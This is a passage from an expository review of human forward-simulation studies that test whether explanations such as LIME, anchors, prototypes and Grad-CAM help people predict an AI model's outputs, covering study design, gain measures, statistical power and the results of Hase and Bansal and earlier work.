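# Human forward-simulation studies: do explanations help people predict what an AI model will do?

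## Simulatability: being able to predict what a model will do

In a forward-simulation study, people try to predict an AI model's outputs, with and without an explanation of how the model works. These studies measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. If the explanation gives true and usable information about the model, people should predict better with it. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2018 and 2023, on the models of those years.

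People want explanations because an accuracy score doesn't measure everything they want from a model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should be ethical and legal as well as productive, although ethics and legality are hard to turn into a number that training can optimise. Someone who can predict what the algorithm will do with a given applicant has at least one way to check it against these goals.

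### Models and explanations

A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs match the known answers reasonably often. In the widely used Adult data set, each row describes a person (education, marital status, weekly working hours and so on), and a label shows whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model trained on these records takes a person's record and outputs either "over $50,000" or "at most $50,000". In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) trained a small neural network (layers of simple numerical units) on this data. Its output was correct for about 83 percent of the test records and wrong for roughly one person in six.

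A post hoc explanation is information extracted from a model after training, and it usually doesn't show the whole calculation. Many are feature attributions, which score each part of an input by its contribution to the output.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a feature attribution method for any classifier. LIME generates many altered copies of a record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. If the model's output for an unmarried person is "at most $50,000", the user might see a large weight on "never married" pointing towards that output and a small weight on long working hours pointing the other way.

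An if-then rule is an anchor for a record if the record satisfies the rule's conditions and the model gives the same output on nearly all randomly varied records that also satisfy them. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets the threshold at 95 percent and gives two anchors for an income model. The model almost always predicts "at most $50,000" for people who have never married and have no capital gain or loss, and "over $50,000" for married people in the United States who work more than 45 hours a week.

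Saliency maps come from work on images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel to rank the pixels by how much a tiny change in each would change the score. On the income model, the same calculation would show how much a tiny change in age or weekly hours would change the score for "over $50,000".

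*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a coarser method for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. It follows the gradients of a class score back only as far as the last convolutional layer and produces a rough map of the image regions important to that score. For example, if a model guessed income from photographs of people's houses, Grad-CAM might highlight the car in the drive. The method doesn't suit a table of personal records, which has no regions to map.

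Prototypes explain an output by pointing to a similar known case. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) presents an early neural network that does this, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a later one that classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head looks like the head of a prototypical sparrow. An income model built this way would output "over $50,000" and show the record of the high earner it rates as most similar. Since the comparison with the prototype produces the prediction, the explanation is part of the model and not strictly post hoc.

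### Strict and weak simulatability

Lipton used "simulatability" in a strict sense, to mean that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. By this standard, a model's size matters more than its type. A decision tree (a flow chart of questions about the input) passes if it is small and fails if it has thousands of branches, and a compact neural network can be more transparent than a long, unwieldy list of rules. Lipton also pointed out that a tree may be far too large to take in whole even though each record follows only a short path through it, so the strict definition may itself have two versions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the strict sense. It calls a model simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, and it limits the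 depth of its decision trees for that reason.

Experiments with people use a weaker notion, in which the person has only to get the output right, by whatever route. Let f(x) be the model's output on an input x, and h(x) the person's prediction of that output after studying whatever the experimenter provides. Simulatability is then the probability of a match over the test inputs:

P( h(x) = f(x) )

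The formula does not include the true answer. If the model predicts that a well-paid surgeon earns "at most $50,000", the participant simulates it correctly by giving that same wrong answer. The score depends not only on the model but also on who the participants are, what they have seen and which inputs the experimenter chose. With two possible outputs, random guessing scores 50 percent on average.

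In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divided the same ability into coverage (how often people think they can predict the model), precision (how often they are then right) and effort. Separating coverage from precision is particularly important for anchors, because a participant who answers only when a rule applies can be very precise while making predictions for only a few records.

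A model can be simulatable in one sense and not in the other. Ribeiro and colleagues explained an income classifier made of 400 decision trees, which nobody could step through in reasonable time, yet two short anchors described its behaviour on 65 percent of the input space with high precision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found the opposite case in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), where they asked people to estimate a model's predictions of apartment prices. One group saw the complete formula, a weighted sum of eight features, which anyone could calculate by hand. When the researchers reanalysed their first two experiments, they found that this group's estimates were the worst, even compared with those of people who saw no formula.

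The weaker notion is justified by a view of what understanding is for. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, argue that people understand a model's rules if they can use the rules they have inferred to correctly predict its output on new cases. They draw on psychological research according to which explanations serve learning and generalisation. The weaker notion also has the practical advantage of applying to models of any size.

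Researchers still use "simulatability" in different ways. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs, which is a difference between two scores. It is clearer to use "simulatability" for the level of accuracy and "predictive gain" for accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them, all else held equal. A model whose outputs are obvious to everybody has high simulatability but leaves almost no room for predictive gain.

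### Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme

The experimental tasks go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that researchers were judging interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on real users doing real work. Suppose a charity uses the income model to decide which applicants must send proof of hardship. The evaluators would give explanations to the charity's caseworkers, count how many of the model's errors they catch, and compare that with the number they catch using explanations written by people. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task but keeps its essence, so researchers can recruit more participants, at lower cost, from the general public. Functionally-grounded evaluation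 involves no people. The researcher optimises a measurable stand-in for clarity, such as the depth of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have shown that the class of models or the measure is a good one.

Simulation tasks belong to the human-grounded level, for which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three possible experiments. Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old who has never married, has no capital gain or loss, and works 40 hours a week in the United States earns at most $50,000.

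In a binary forced choice, the participant sees two explanations and picks the one they think is better. In this example, the two might be a LIME list of weights and the anchor about people who have never married. The task is quick, but it measures only preference, and a participant can complete it without learning anything about the model.

In forward simulation, the participant receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. For example, the input might be a record of a married American who works 50 hours a week. A participant who knows the anchor for married people should answer "over $50,000", while one who doesn't must rely on general knowledge of who earns what. The input must differ from those the explanations cover, because an explanation of the same record can give the answer away, as a LIME display does when it includes the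 model's predicted probability.

In counterfactual simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, the participant sees an input, its output and an explanation, and works out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. For the unmarried person of 30, a participant using the two anchors might answer that the person would have to marry and work six more hours a week. Hase and Bansal reversed the task because collecting edits from participants does not scale well. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the experimenter edits an input whose output is already known, and the participant predicts the model's new output. If the edit only raises the working week to 50 hours, the anchor for unmarried people still applies and the output should stay the same. If the edit makes the person married but keeps the working week at 40 hours, neither anchor applies and the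 participant has to guess. An anchor describes what is enough to produce an output, not what would change it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and satisfaction

Researchers also evaluate explanations by several other standards that people easily confuse with simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) groups current practice under faithfulness, plausibility and utility. It counts predicting a model's behaviour as a test of utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach a concrete goal.

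Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) place forward simulation among the tests of faithfulness that assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a model's output on every input and still mislead people about the model, because correlated features can stand in for one another. Suppose income records list both years of schooling and highest qualification, and each determines the other. If the model used only the years and the explanation mentioned only the qualification, anyone following the explanation would predict every output correctly but be wrong about which column the model uses. Conversely, a complete list of a network's parameters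 is perfectly faithful, as Colin and colleagues observe, but far too complex for a person to predict anything from it.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that it does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful or the model is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Highlighted punctuation is an implausible explanation, but it can raise simulatability a good deal. If the task has two possible outputs, a participant who has noticed the pattern and knows the right answer can infer that the model gave the other one. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that asking people whether an explanation looks faithful measures only plausibility, since people who could judge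 its faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model, either by acting on a single prediction or by deploying the model. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the formula of a model with only two features were the best at simulating it, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant evidence that they followed its predictions more closely than other participants did. Misleading explanations can increase trust. When Lakkaraju and Bastani gave legal experts an explanation that left out a bail model's use of race and gender, the experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than when they saw its actual rules.

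User satisfaction is how much people say they like an explanation or find it helpful. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. A composite of several methods received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve how well people predicted the model.

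## Predictive gain: isolating what an explanation adds

Suppose people correctly predict an income model's output for 80 percent of new records after studying LIME explanations. The score on its own doesn't show that the explanations helped. The participants may already know who tends to earn what, or they may have noticed patterns in the example outputs that came with the explanations. A study also needs the score of people who had no explanations. If h₁(x) is a person's prediction with explanations and h₀(x) the prediction without them, then

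predictive gain = P( h₁(x) = f(x) ) − P( h₀(x) = f(x) )

Most of the work in designing a study goes into making the two conditions alike in everything except the explanation.

### Hase and Bansal's tests

In 2020 Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first experiments to fully isolate the effect of explanations on simulatability. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and excluded three of them for low screening scores or implausibly fast work. Each test paired one explanation method with one kind of data, either income records or short excerpts from film reviews, which a second model sorted into positive and negative. The forward simulation test has four phases:

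1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. The examples disappear, and the participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The examples disappear again, and the participant makes a fresh prediction for each of the inputs from phase 2.

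The gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

The counterfactual simulation test has only two rounds. In the first, the participant sees the original input, its true label and the model's output, and predicts the output for each edited input. In the second, the participant also sees an explanation of the original output. A program edited income records by changing one to three randomly chosen columns to random new values, and edited reviews by replacing a few words with words of similar meaning. Hase and Bansal selected the edits so that half changed the model's output. Someone who always repeated the original output would therefore score 50 percent.

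#### Separate explained and test items

The 16 explained examples are kept apart from the test inputs to prevent explanation leakage, in which an explanation gives away the model's output. Colin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary attribution method that encodes only the model's output, for example by tinting an image red for one class and blue for the other. Participants who saw the tint on the test images would predict every output correctly without learning anything about how the model works. Real methods can leak the output less obviously. If nearly all the weights in a LIME list favour "over $50,000", the reader can infer the output without understanding why those weights are large. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stays on the screen, but it concerns the original input, whose output the participant already knows.

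According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies had used the same items for explanation and for prediction. The same flaw appears in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), where participants classified 20 texts from each of two datasets without help, then predicted the model's output for texts while seeing the explanation of that output. *ConSim* (2025) withholds explanations during the test because they would leak the label. Even when the items are separate, Poché and colleagues found that language models in the participant's role can bypass the explanation in other ways.

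#### An unexplained baseline

People learn a good deal from examples alone. Before seeing any explanations, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted about 71 percent of the income model's outputs and 63 percent of the review model's, where guessing would score 50 percent. With LIME, accuracy on the income model rose to about 82 percent, a gain of about 11 points. Without the baseline, a reader might credit LIME with all 32 points above chance.

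The baseline also has to include any other information the explanation carries. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied prose explanations that a language model had written from attribution scores and from statistics on a forecasting model's past errors. If they had compared the prose with nothing, they would have credited it with the value of the numbers it repeated, so they provided the scores and statistics in both conditions and added the prose in only one. Language models standing in for human readers judged the size of the forecast's error correctly 41.7 percent of the time without the prose and 39.2 percent with it.

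#### A balanced test set

Hase and Bansal's income model was right about 83 percent of the time, so a participant who always gave the true label would match the model's output equally often. On a test set balanced so that the model is right on half of the items, the same strategy scores 50 percent.

The result doesn't depend on perfect knowledge. Let a be the share of test items on which the model is right, and suppose a participant gives the true label with probability q, regardless of whether the model got that item right. With two possible outputs, the participant matches the model when both are right or both are wrong:

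P(match) = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

For a participant who knows the true label nine times in ten, this is 76 percent when a is 0.83. When a is 0.5, it is 50 percent for any q, so knowing the subject no longer raises the score by itself. Hase and Bansal also balanced the items by output. Without this balancing, if the model answered "at most $50,000" for 80 percent of the test records, a participant could score 80 percent by always giving that answer.

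The model errs more often in a balanced test set than in ordinary use, so an explanation's gain can be positive in one and negative in the other. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 40 to 60 percent on records where the model is wrong, but lowers it from 80 to 70 percent on records where the model is right. On a balanced set, overall accuracy rises from 60 to 65 percent. In ordinary use, where the model is right on 83 percent of records, it falls from about 73 to about 68 percent. If a study reports accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs, readers can work out both figures.

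A balanced set also requires many model errors, which limits the choice of task. For their test on ordinary photographs, Colin and colleagues chose red foxes and kit foxes because their model often confused the two. They didn't balance their test on leaves from two plant families because they expected participants from an online work platform to know no botany.

#### Forced answers

In the 2018 experiments on anchors, participants could decline to predict, which favours explanations that cover few cases. If an anchor applies to eight of 32 test records, a participant who answers only those eight, and gets them all right, has a precision of 100 percent. If the participant must also guess the other 24, the expected score is 20 out of 32, or 62.5 percent. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, and in their talk on the paper they mentioned penalising abstentions as an alternative.

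Forcing participants to answer adds noise to their scores. The number of correct answers among 24 pure guesses has a standard deviation of about 2.4, which is nearly 8 percentage points on a 32-item test. Forced answers also hide whether the participant knew when the anchor applied, which matters if people in the real setting can ask a colleague or leave a case undecided.

### Separate groups

Hase and Bansal concluded that any improvement between the two rounds of predictions must come from the explanations. Colin and colleagues objected that every participant had made predictions without explanations first. By the last phase, participants had studied the examples twice and were answering questions they had already answered once, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Tiredness could also have made their later predictions worse. Reversing the order for half of the participants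 wouldn't help much, because they would still remember the explanations when they had to predict without them.

If practice adds four points to everyone's score, an explanation accounts for only seven points of an 11-point gain, but the difference between two explanation methods stays the same. Regression to the mean can also inflate gains, because people who score badly at first through bad luck tend to do better the next time whatever they read. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups whose first scores were above the overall average or within 1.15 points of it.

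Colin and colleagues also objected that participants saw the true labels while they were learning. They argued that the labels serve no purpose in predicting the model and can bias people. This objection seems weaker, since participants saw the labels in both rounds, so the labels alone can't create a difference between rounds. They could still change how participants use an explanation, for instance by drawing attention to whether the model is right rather than to what it responds to.

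Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to only one condition and showed no true labels. They recruited 1,150 people online and, for each of three image tasks, analysed data from about 30 people in each of eight groups. Six groups each saw explanations from a different attribution method, one saw no explanations, and one saw a placebo. Each participant studied five images with the model's outputs, predicted the outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images.

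Participants saw no explanations while making their predictions. The five images from the current session stayed available, because participants in Hase and Bansal's study had reported difficulty remembering what they had learned. This also let the researchers check for inattention. They included a test image in each session whose answer was still on the screen, and excluded anyone who got it wrong.

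Separate groups remove practice effects from the comparison, and researchers can test a new method later without repeating the old ones. Colin and colleagues estimate that adding a method costs about $50 per task. But differences between people cancel out only when each participant serves as their own comparison. With separate groups, a few more quick learners in one group can look like an effect of the explanation, so researchers need a larger sample.

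Hiding explanations at test also has a drawback. It measures whether people can extract a general rule and apply it to new cases, so it misses the benefit of explanations that help only while people can see them. Hase and Bansal suspected that their prototype explanations were of this kind, because the explanations helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test. Keeping examples in view means participants don't have to remember them, but it also lets participants copy the output of the most similar example without understanding any rule.

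Hong and Roth (2026) still used the older order in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, where 28 volunteers predicted a language model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

### Placebo explanations

People who see explanations receive more information than people who see none, but they also have more to look at and may spend longer on each example or take the task more seriously. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to comply with a request that came with a reason, even when the reason conveyed no meaningful information. The survey found that most studies compared explanations with no explanation, and it discusses a proposal to use placebo explanations as the baseline instead.

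With a placebo group, the total gain splits into two parts:

with − without = (placebo − without) + (with − placebo)

The first bracket measures the effect of having something that looks like an explanation, and the second measures the effect of the explanation's content. Colin and colleagues' placebo was a map of the parts of an image that stand out to the eye, calculated without reference to the model. On the three tasks, accuracy with the placebo was 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 times the accuracy without explanations. There was no sign that extra engagement raised scores, and the placebo may have misled people a little on two of the tasks. A misleading placebo makes the real explanation look better than it is, so it is a poor substitute for the baseline without explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends a baseline without explanations and,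 in comparative studies, another with something like random explanations.

Researchers can also make a placebo by shuffling real explanations among cases, which preserves their style and length. Lukassen and colleagues did this with their language-model judges, whose accuracy was 45.0 percent with no explanation, 45.8 percent with a shuffled one and 47.9 percent with the right one. Adding text made the judges report more confidence, whatever its content.

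Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a more demanding control. They replaced a language model's explanation of its answer with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and most of the gain remained. A sensible account of why someone might give an answer carries real information about the task, so the substitute isn't a true placebo. The comparison isolates only the information an explanation contains about the particular model that wrote it.

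### Difference, ratio and normalized gain

Researchers have expressed the result of these comparisons in three ways. Predictive gain is the plain difference. Colin and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. Their Utility-K is the accuracy of people who have studied K examples with explanations, divided by the accuracy of people who have studied the same examples without them:

Utility-K = with / without

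A value of 1 means no effect. Utility combines the results for different amounts of study and is defined as the area under the curve of Utility-K against K. The published scores are on the same scale as Utility-K and match the plain average of the ratios from the three sessions.

Mayne and colleagues divide the difference by the largest improvement that was still possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain:

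NSG = (with − without) / (1 − without)

This is the share of people's errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, errors fall from 30 to 21 in every hundred answers, so the explanation removes 9 of 30, or 0.30. If accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent, it removes 3 of 10, which is also 0.30. The difference and the ratio both make the second improvement look much smaller. The table adds results from two of the experiments. The Grad-CAM rows come from a task in which a model told huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds.

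| Comparison | Without | With | Difference | Ratio | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, low baseline | 70% | 79% | 9 points | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| Worked example, high baseline | 90% | 93% | 3 points | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| LIME on income records (Hase and Bansal) | 70.7% | 82.0% | 11.3 points | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM after 5 images (Colin and colleagues) | 55.7% | 77.6% | 21.9 points | 1.39 | 0.49 |
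| Grad-CAM after 10 images | 66.2% | 85.7% | 19.5 points | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM after 15 images | 62.9% | 84.1% | 21.2 points | 1.34 | 0.57 |

Between the fifth and the tenth image, the benefit of Grad-CAM shrinks when measured by the difference or the ratio but grows when measured by NSG, because the baseline changed. When several methods share one baseline, all three measures rank them in the same order, so the choice of measure matters mainly for comparisons across tasks, sessions or groups of people.

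Each measure has its own weakness in such comparisons. The difference is limited by the baseline, so it cannot exceed 10 points from a baseline of 90 percent. The ratio is also limited, and can reach 2 from a baseline of 50 percent but only 1.11 from a baseline of 90 percent. NSG can in principle reach 1 from any baseline, but Mayne and colleagues warn that it becomes unstable when the baseline is high. An error of 3 points in the measured difference shifts NSG by 0.10 at a baseline of 70 percent and by 0.30 at a baseline of 90 percent. A shift of 0.30 would erase the whole effect in the second worked example.

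Physics teachers have used the NSG formula since 1998, under the name normalized gain, to compare test scores before and after a course. Hake, who introduced it there, explains it in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* as the actual gain divided by the maximum possible gain. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) analysed 89 science courses with 4,551 students and found that normalized gain was higher in classes that had started with higher scores (a correlation of 0.43). Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the spread of the scores, showed no reliable relationship with starting scores. The researchers concluded that normalized gain is biased in favour of groups that start ahead, which suggests some caution in using NSG.

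A simulation study that used NSG to compare experts with novices could have the same problem, although the bias may not always be in the same direction. Among the programs that Mayne and colleagues used as simulators, accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent for the one with the lowest baseline and from 79.4 to 84.2 percent for the one with the highest, giving NSG values of 0.34 and 0.23. Normalizing reduced the difference between their gains but did not eliminate it. Publishing both accuracies is safest because readers can then calculate any of the three measures.

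### How many answers a study needs

Even a well-controlled study can miss a real gain if it collects too few answers. Statistical power, in the definition of *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), is roughly the probability that a test will detect a true effect. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 75 percent, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this with two separate groups and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The number of independent answers they need in each group is approximately

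n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent threshold and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With these numbers,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

To detect a gain half as large, researchers need roughly four times as many answers, because the formula divides by the square of the gain.

Answers from one person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In Colin and colleagues' design, each person gives 21 answers, so a correlation of only 0.05 would double the requirement to 2,500 answers, or about 120 people per group. With their 30 people per group and the same assumed correlation, they could reliably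 detect only gains of about 10 points or more. They could easily detect an effect the size of Grad-CAM's on the huskies and wolves, but could not reliably detect a gain of five points.

Testing the same people twice on the same items requires far fewer answers, because only the answers that change between rounds carry information about the gain. If 10 percent of answers change from wrong to right and 5 percent from right to wrong, the gain is again five points, and fewer than 500 independent pairs of answers would give 80 percent power. The smaller sample is the main argument for Hase and Bansal's design, but a researcher has to weigh it against the practice effects.

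The choice of items also adds uncertainty. Hase and Bansal gave all participants working with the same kind of data the same items, so that no method would benefit from an easier set. But this means that adding participants doesn't show how the explanations would work on other items. To account for both sources of uncertainty, they calculated margins of error with a block bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples of participants and items from those in the study and records how much the estimated gain varies. The margins were wide; for LIME on film reviews, the estimated gain was 0.99 points, plus or minus 9.58.

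*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 126 quantitative user studies and found that 111 reported no power analysis, which researchers use to plan sample size in advance.

Low power also distorts the positive results. With a margin of 9 points, only an estimated gain of more than 9 points counts as significant, so if the true gain is 4 points, every significant gain will overstate it. Testing many methods also makes false positives more likely. If ten independent comparisons all test useless explanations, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40 percent. The Bonferroni correction, which is common, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two kinds of data. Their clearest result in that comparison, for LIME on income records, had a p-value of 0.014, which is above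 the corrected threshold of 0.005. Colin and colleagues used a test that corrects for multiple comparisons.

### What a null result can show

A non-significant result doesn't show that the explanations had no effect. The interval for LIME on film reviews runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11, so the explanations could have been useless or very helpful, though a gain of 20 points is unlikely. Hase and Bansal rightly concluded that other methods may improve simulatability and that their measurements were not precise enough to tell.

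In Hong and Roth's study, participants' prediction accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent when they received explanations, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700. A study comparing separate groups would need about 9,200 independent answers per group to detect a gain of that size reliably. Hong and Roth call the result a modest improvement and acknowledge that their sample had limited power to detect small effects, but a gain this small from 700 predictions is very weak evidence that explanations helped.

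To support the claim that an explanation adds nothing important, researchers must first choose the range of gains they consider unimportant, then show that the whole interval for the gain lies within it. This takes more data than detecting a gain. Suppose the range is 5 points either way, the baseline is 70 percent and the explanation has no effect. Two separate groups would need about 1,770 independent answers each for an 80 percent chance that the 95 percent interval fits inside the range.

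Lukassen and colleagues use a Bayesian version of this method. They treat effects of up to roughly 5 points as equivalent to none, and accept equivalence only if at least 95 percent of the probability falls within that range. When they compared judges who had the prose explanation, the scores and the statistics with judges who had none of these, only 34.8 percent of the probability fell within the range. So although the difference was not significant, their data leave open whether this information helps.

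A precise null result still applies only to the conditions tested. Participants may have had no room to improve. Hong and Roth found that many people predicted the answer correctly without an explanation when a follow-up question was nearly a paraphrase of the original. The display may also have been confusing, or the time too short. Researchers can check for a faulty procedure by including a task on which explanations are already known to help. Colin and colleagues used the huskies and wolves because explanations had revealed the model's reliance on the background in earlier work. Three of their six methods produced significant gains on that task, so a faulty procedure is a less likely reason that none did on the foxes.

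## Attribution methods tested on text and tables

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on film reviews and income records: LIME, anchors, prototypes, a decision boundary method, and a composite of the other four. The decision boundary method searches for the smallest edit that flips the model's output and shows the changes one at a time. After exclusions, 29 students remained. Ten of them returned for a second test with different data and a different method, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

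The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error. The first two result columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
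| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold were significant at the 5 percent level: LIME on income records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). The 39 tests covered ten pairings of method and data, or about four tests per pairing, so the margins of error are wide. The true effect of the composite on film reviews, for example, could plausibly be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

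The table contains 20 comparisons. If every explanation were useless, about one would pass the threshold by chance. If the comparisons were also independent, two or more would pass about a quarter of the time. They overlap, so that figure is approximate, but two successes are not much more than we would expect by chance. The experiment is better evidence against large, general benefits than for the two gains.

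### Two film reviews

Hase and Bansal also examined single items from the counterfactual test to see how an explanation might help or fail. In one, the model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and its output stayed positive when the sentence was changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Among people given LIME or prototype explanations, three of six answers were correct before the explanation and five of six afterwards.

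LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit did not change. It gave a smaller negative weight to "sucks", which the edit replaced with a word of similar meaning. A reader could therefore infer that the output would probably stay the same. The prototype was another review that followed criticism with faint praise. The explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two reviews similar, and the edit kept both.

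The other item was originally "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model also classified as positive. It was edited to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the model classified as negative. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after the explanations, and no method improved on its earlier score.

Each explanation failed for a different reason. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", which the edit had removed, so the rule no longer applied. LIME listed five words with weights below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. The edit had changed three of them, but their weights were too small to suggest that the output would flip. The decision boundary method showed a different edit that made the review negative, but participants could not tell whether the two edits were alike in the ways that affected the model's output. The prototype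 explanation did not identify any important words.

Hase and Bansal concluded that better explanations would have to separate what is necessary for an output from what is merely sufficient. The edited reviews are in odd English, which may have made the task harder than predicting the model on real reviews.

### Ratings and accuracy

Participants gave LIME the highest average rating on both kinds of data, 4.78 out of 7 for reviews and 5.36 for income records, although the estimated gains in prediction accuracy were 1 point and 11 points. Hase and Bansal also checked whether people who rated an explanation highly in the counterfactual test were more likely to predict the edited input correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for income records.

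These ranges include zero, so there is no evidence that ratings predict accuracy. The ranges also include effects large enough to be useful, and Hase and Bansal say they have not shown that no relationship exists. A researcher therefore can't substitute a satisfaction survey for a prediction test without first showing that the two agree.

### Earlier positive results

Two studies from 2018 had reported much more encouraging results. In the experiment that introduced anchors, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. On income records, the predictions they chose to make were right 54.8 percent of the time without an explanation, 68.3 percent after one LIME explanation, and 100 percent after one anchor. Each prediction took them 13 seconds with an anchor and about 29 with LIME.

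But the students could say "I don't know", and with one anchor they answered only 43 percent of the income questions. The final column below estimates what they would have scored if they had flipped a coin for the rest. The second data set concerns recidivism, or whether a released prisoner offends again.

| Data and explanation | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall with coin flips |
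|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 79.6% | 54.8% | about 54% |
| Income, one LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | about 66% |
| Income, one anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | about 72% |
| Income, two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | about 81% |
| Income, two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | about 73% |
| Recidivism, none | 63.5% | 83.1% | about 71% |
| Recidivism, one LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | about 77% |
| Recidivism, one anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | about 62% |
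| Recidivism, two LIME | 63.1% | 72.9% | about 64% |
| Recidivism, two anchors | 45.4% | 95.8% | about 71% |

The advantage of anchors largely disappears under this assumption. On income records, LIME is ahead after two explanations, which fits Hase and Bansal's later result on the same data set. On recidivism, students who see anchors do no better than students who see no explanation. These estimates are rough because people may do better than chance when they are unsure. The experiment also used random test records instead of a balanced set.

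Anchors still taught the students when to make a prediction, which is a different achievement from being able to predict the model in general.

The other positive result came from Nguyen's *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (2018). Online workers read film reviews, or newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism, in which a program had highlighted the 10 or 20 words that mattered most to a neural network. They guessed the network's output. The experiment collected 15,300 judgements, far more than most studies of this kind.

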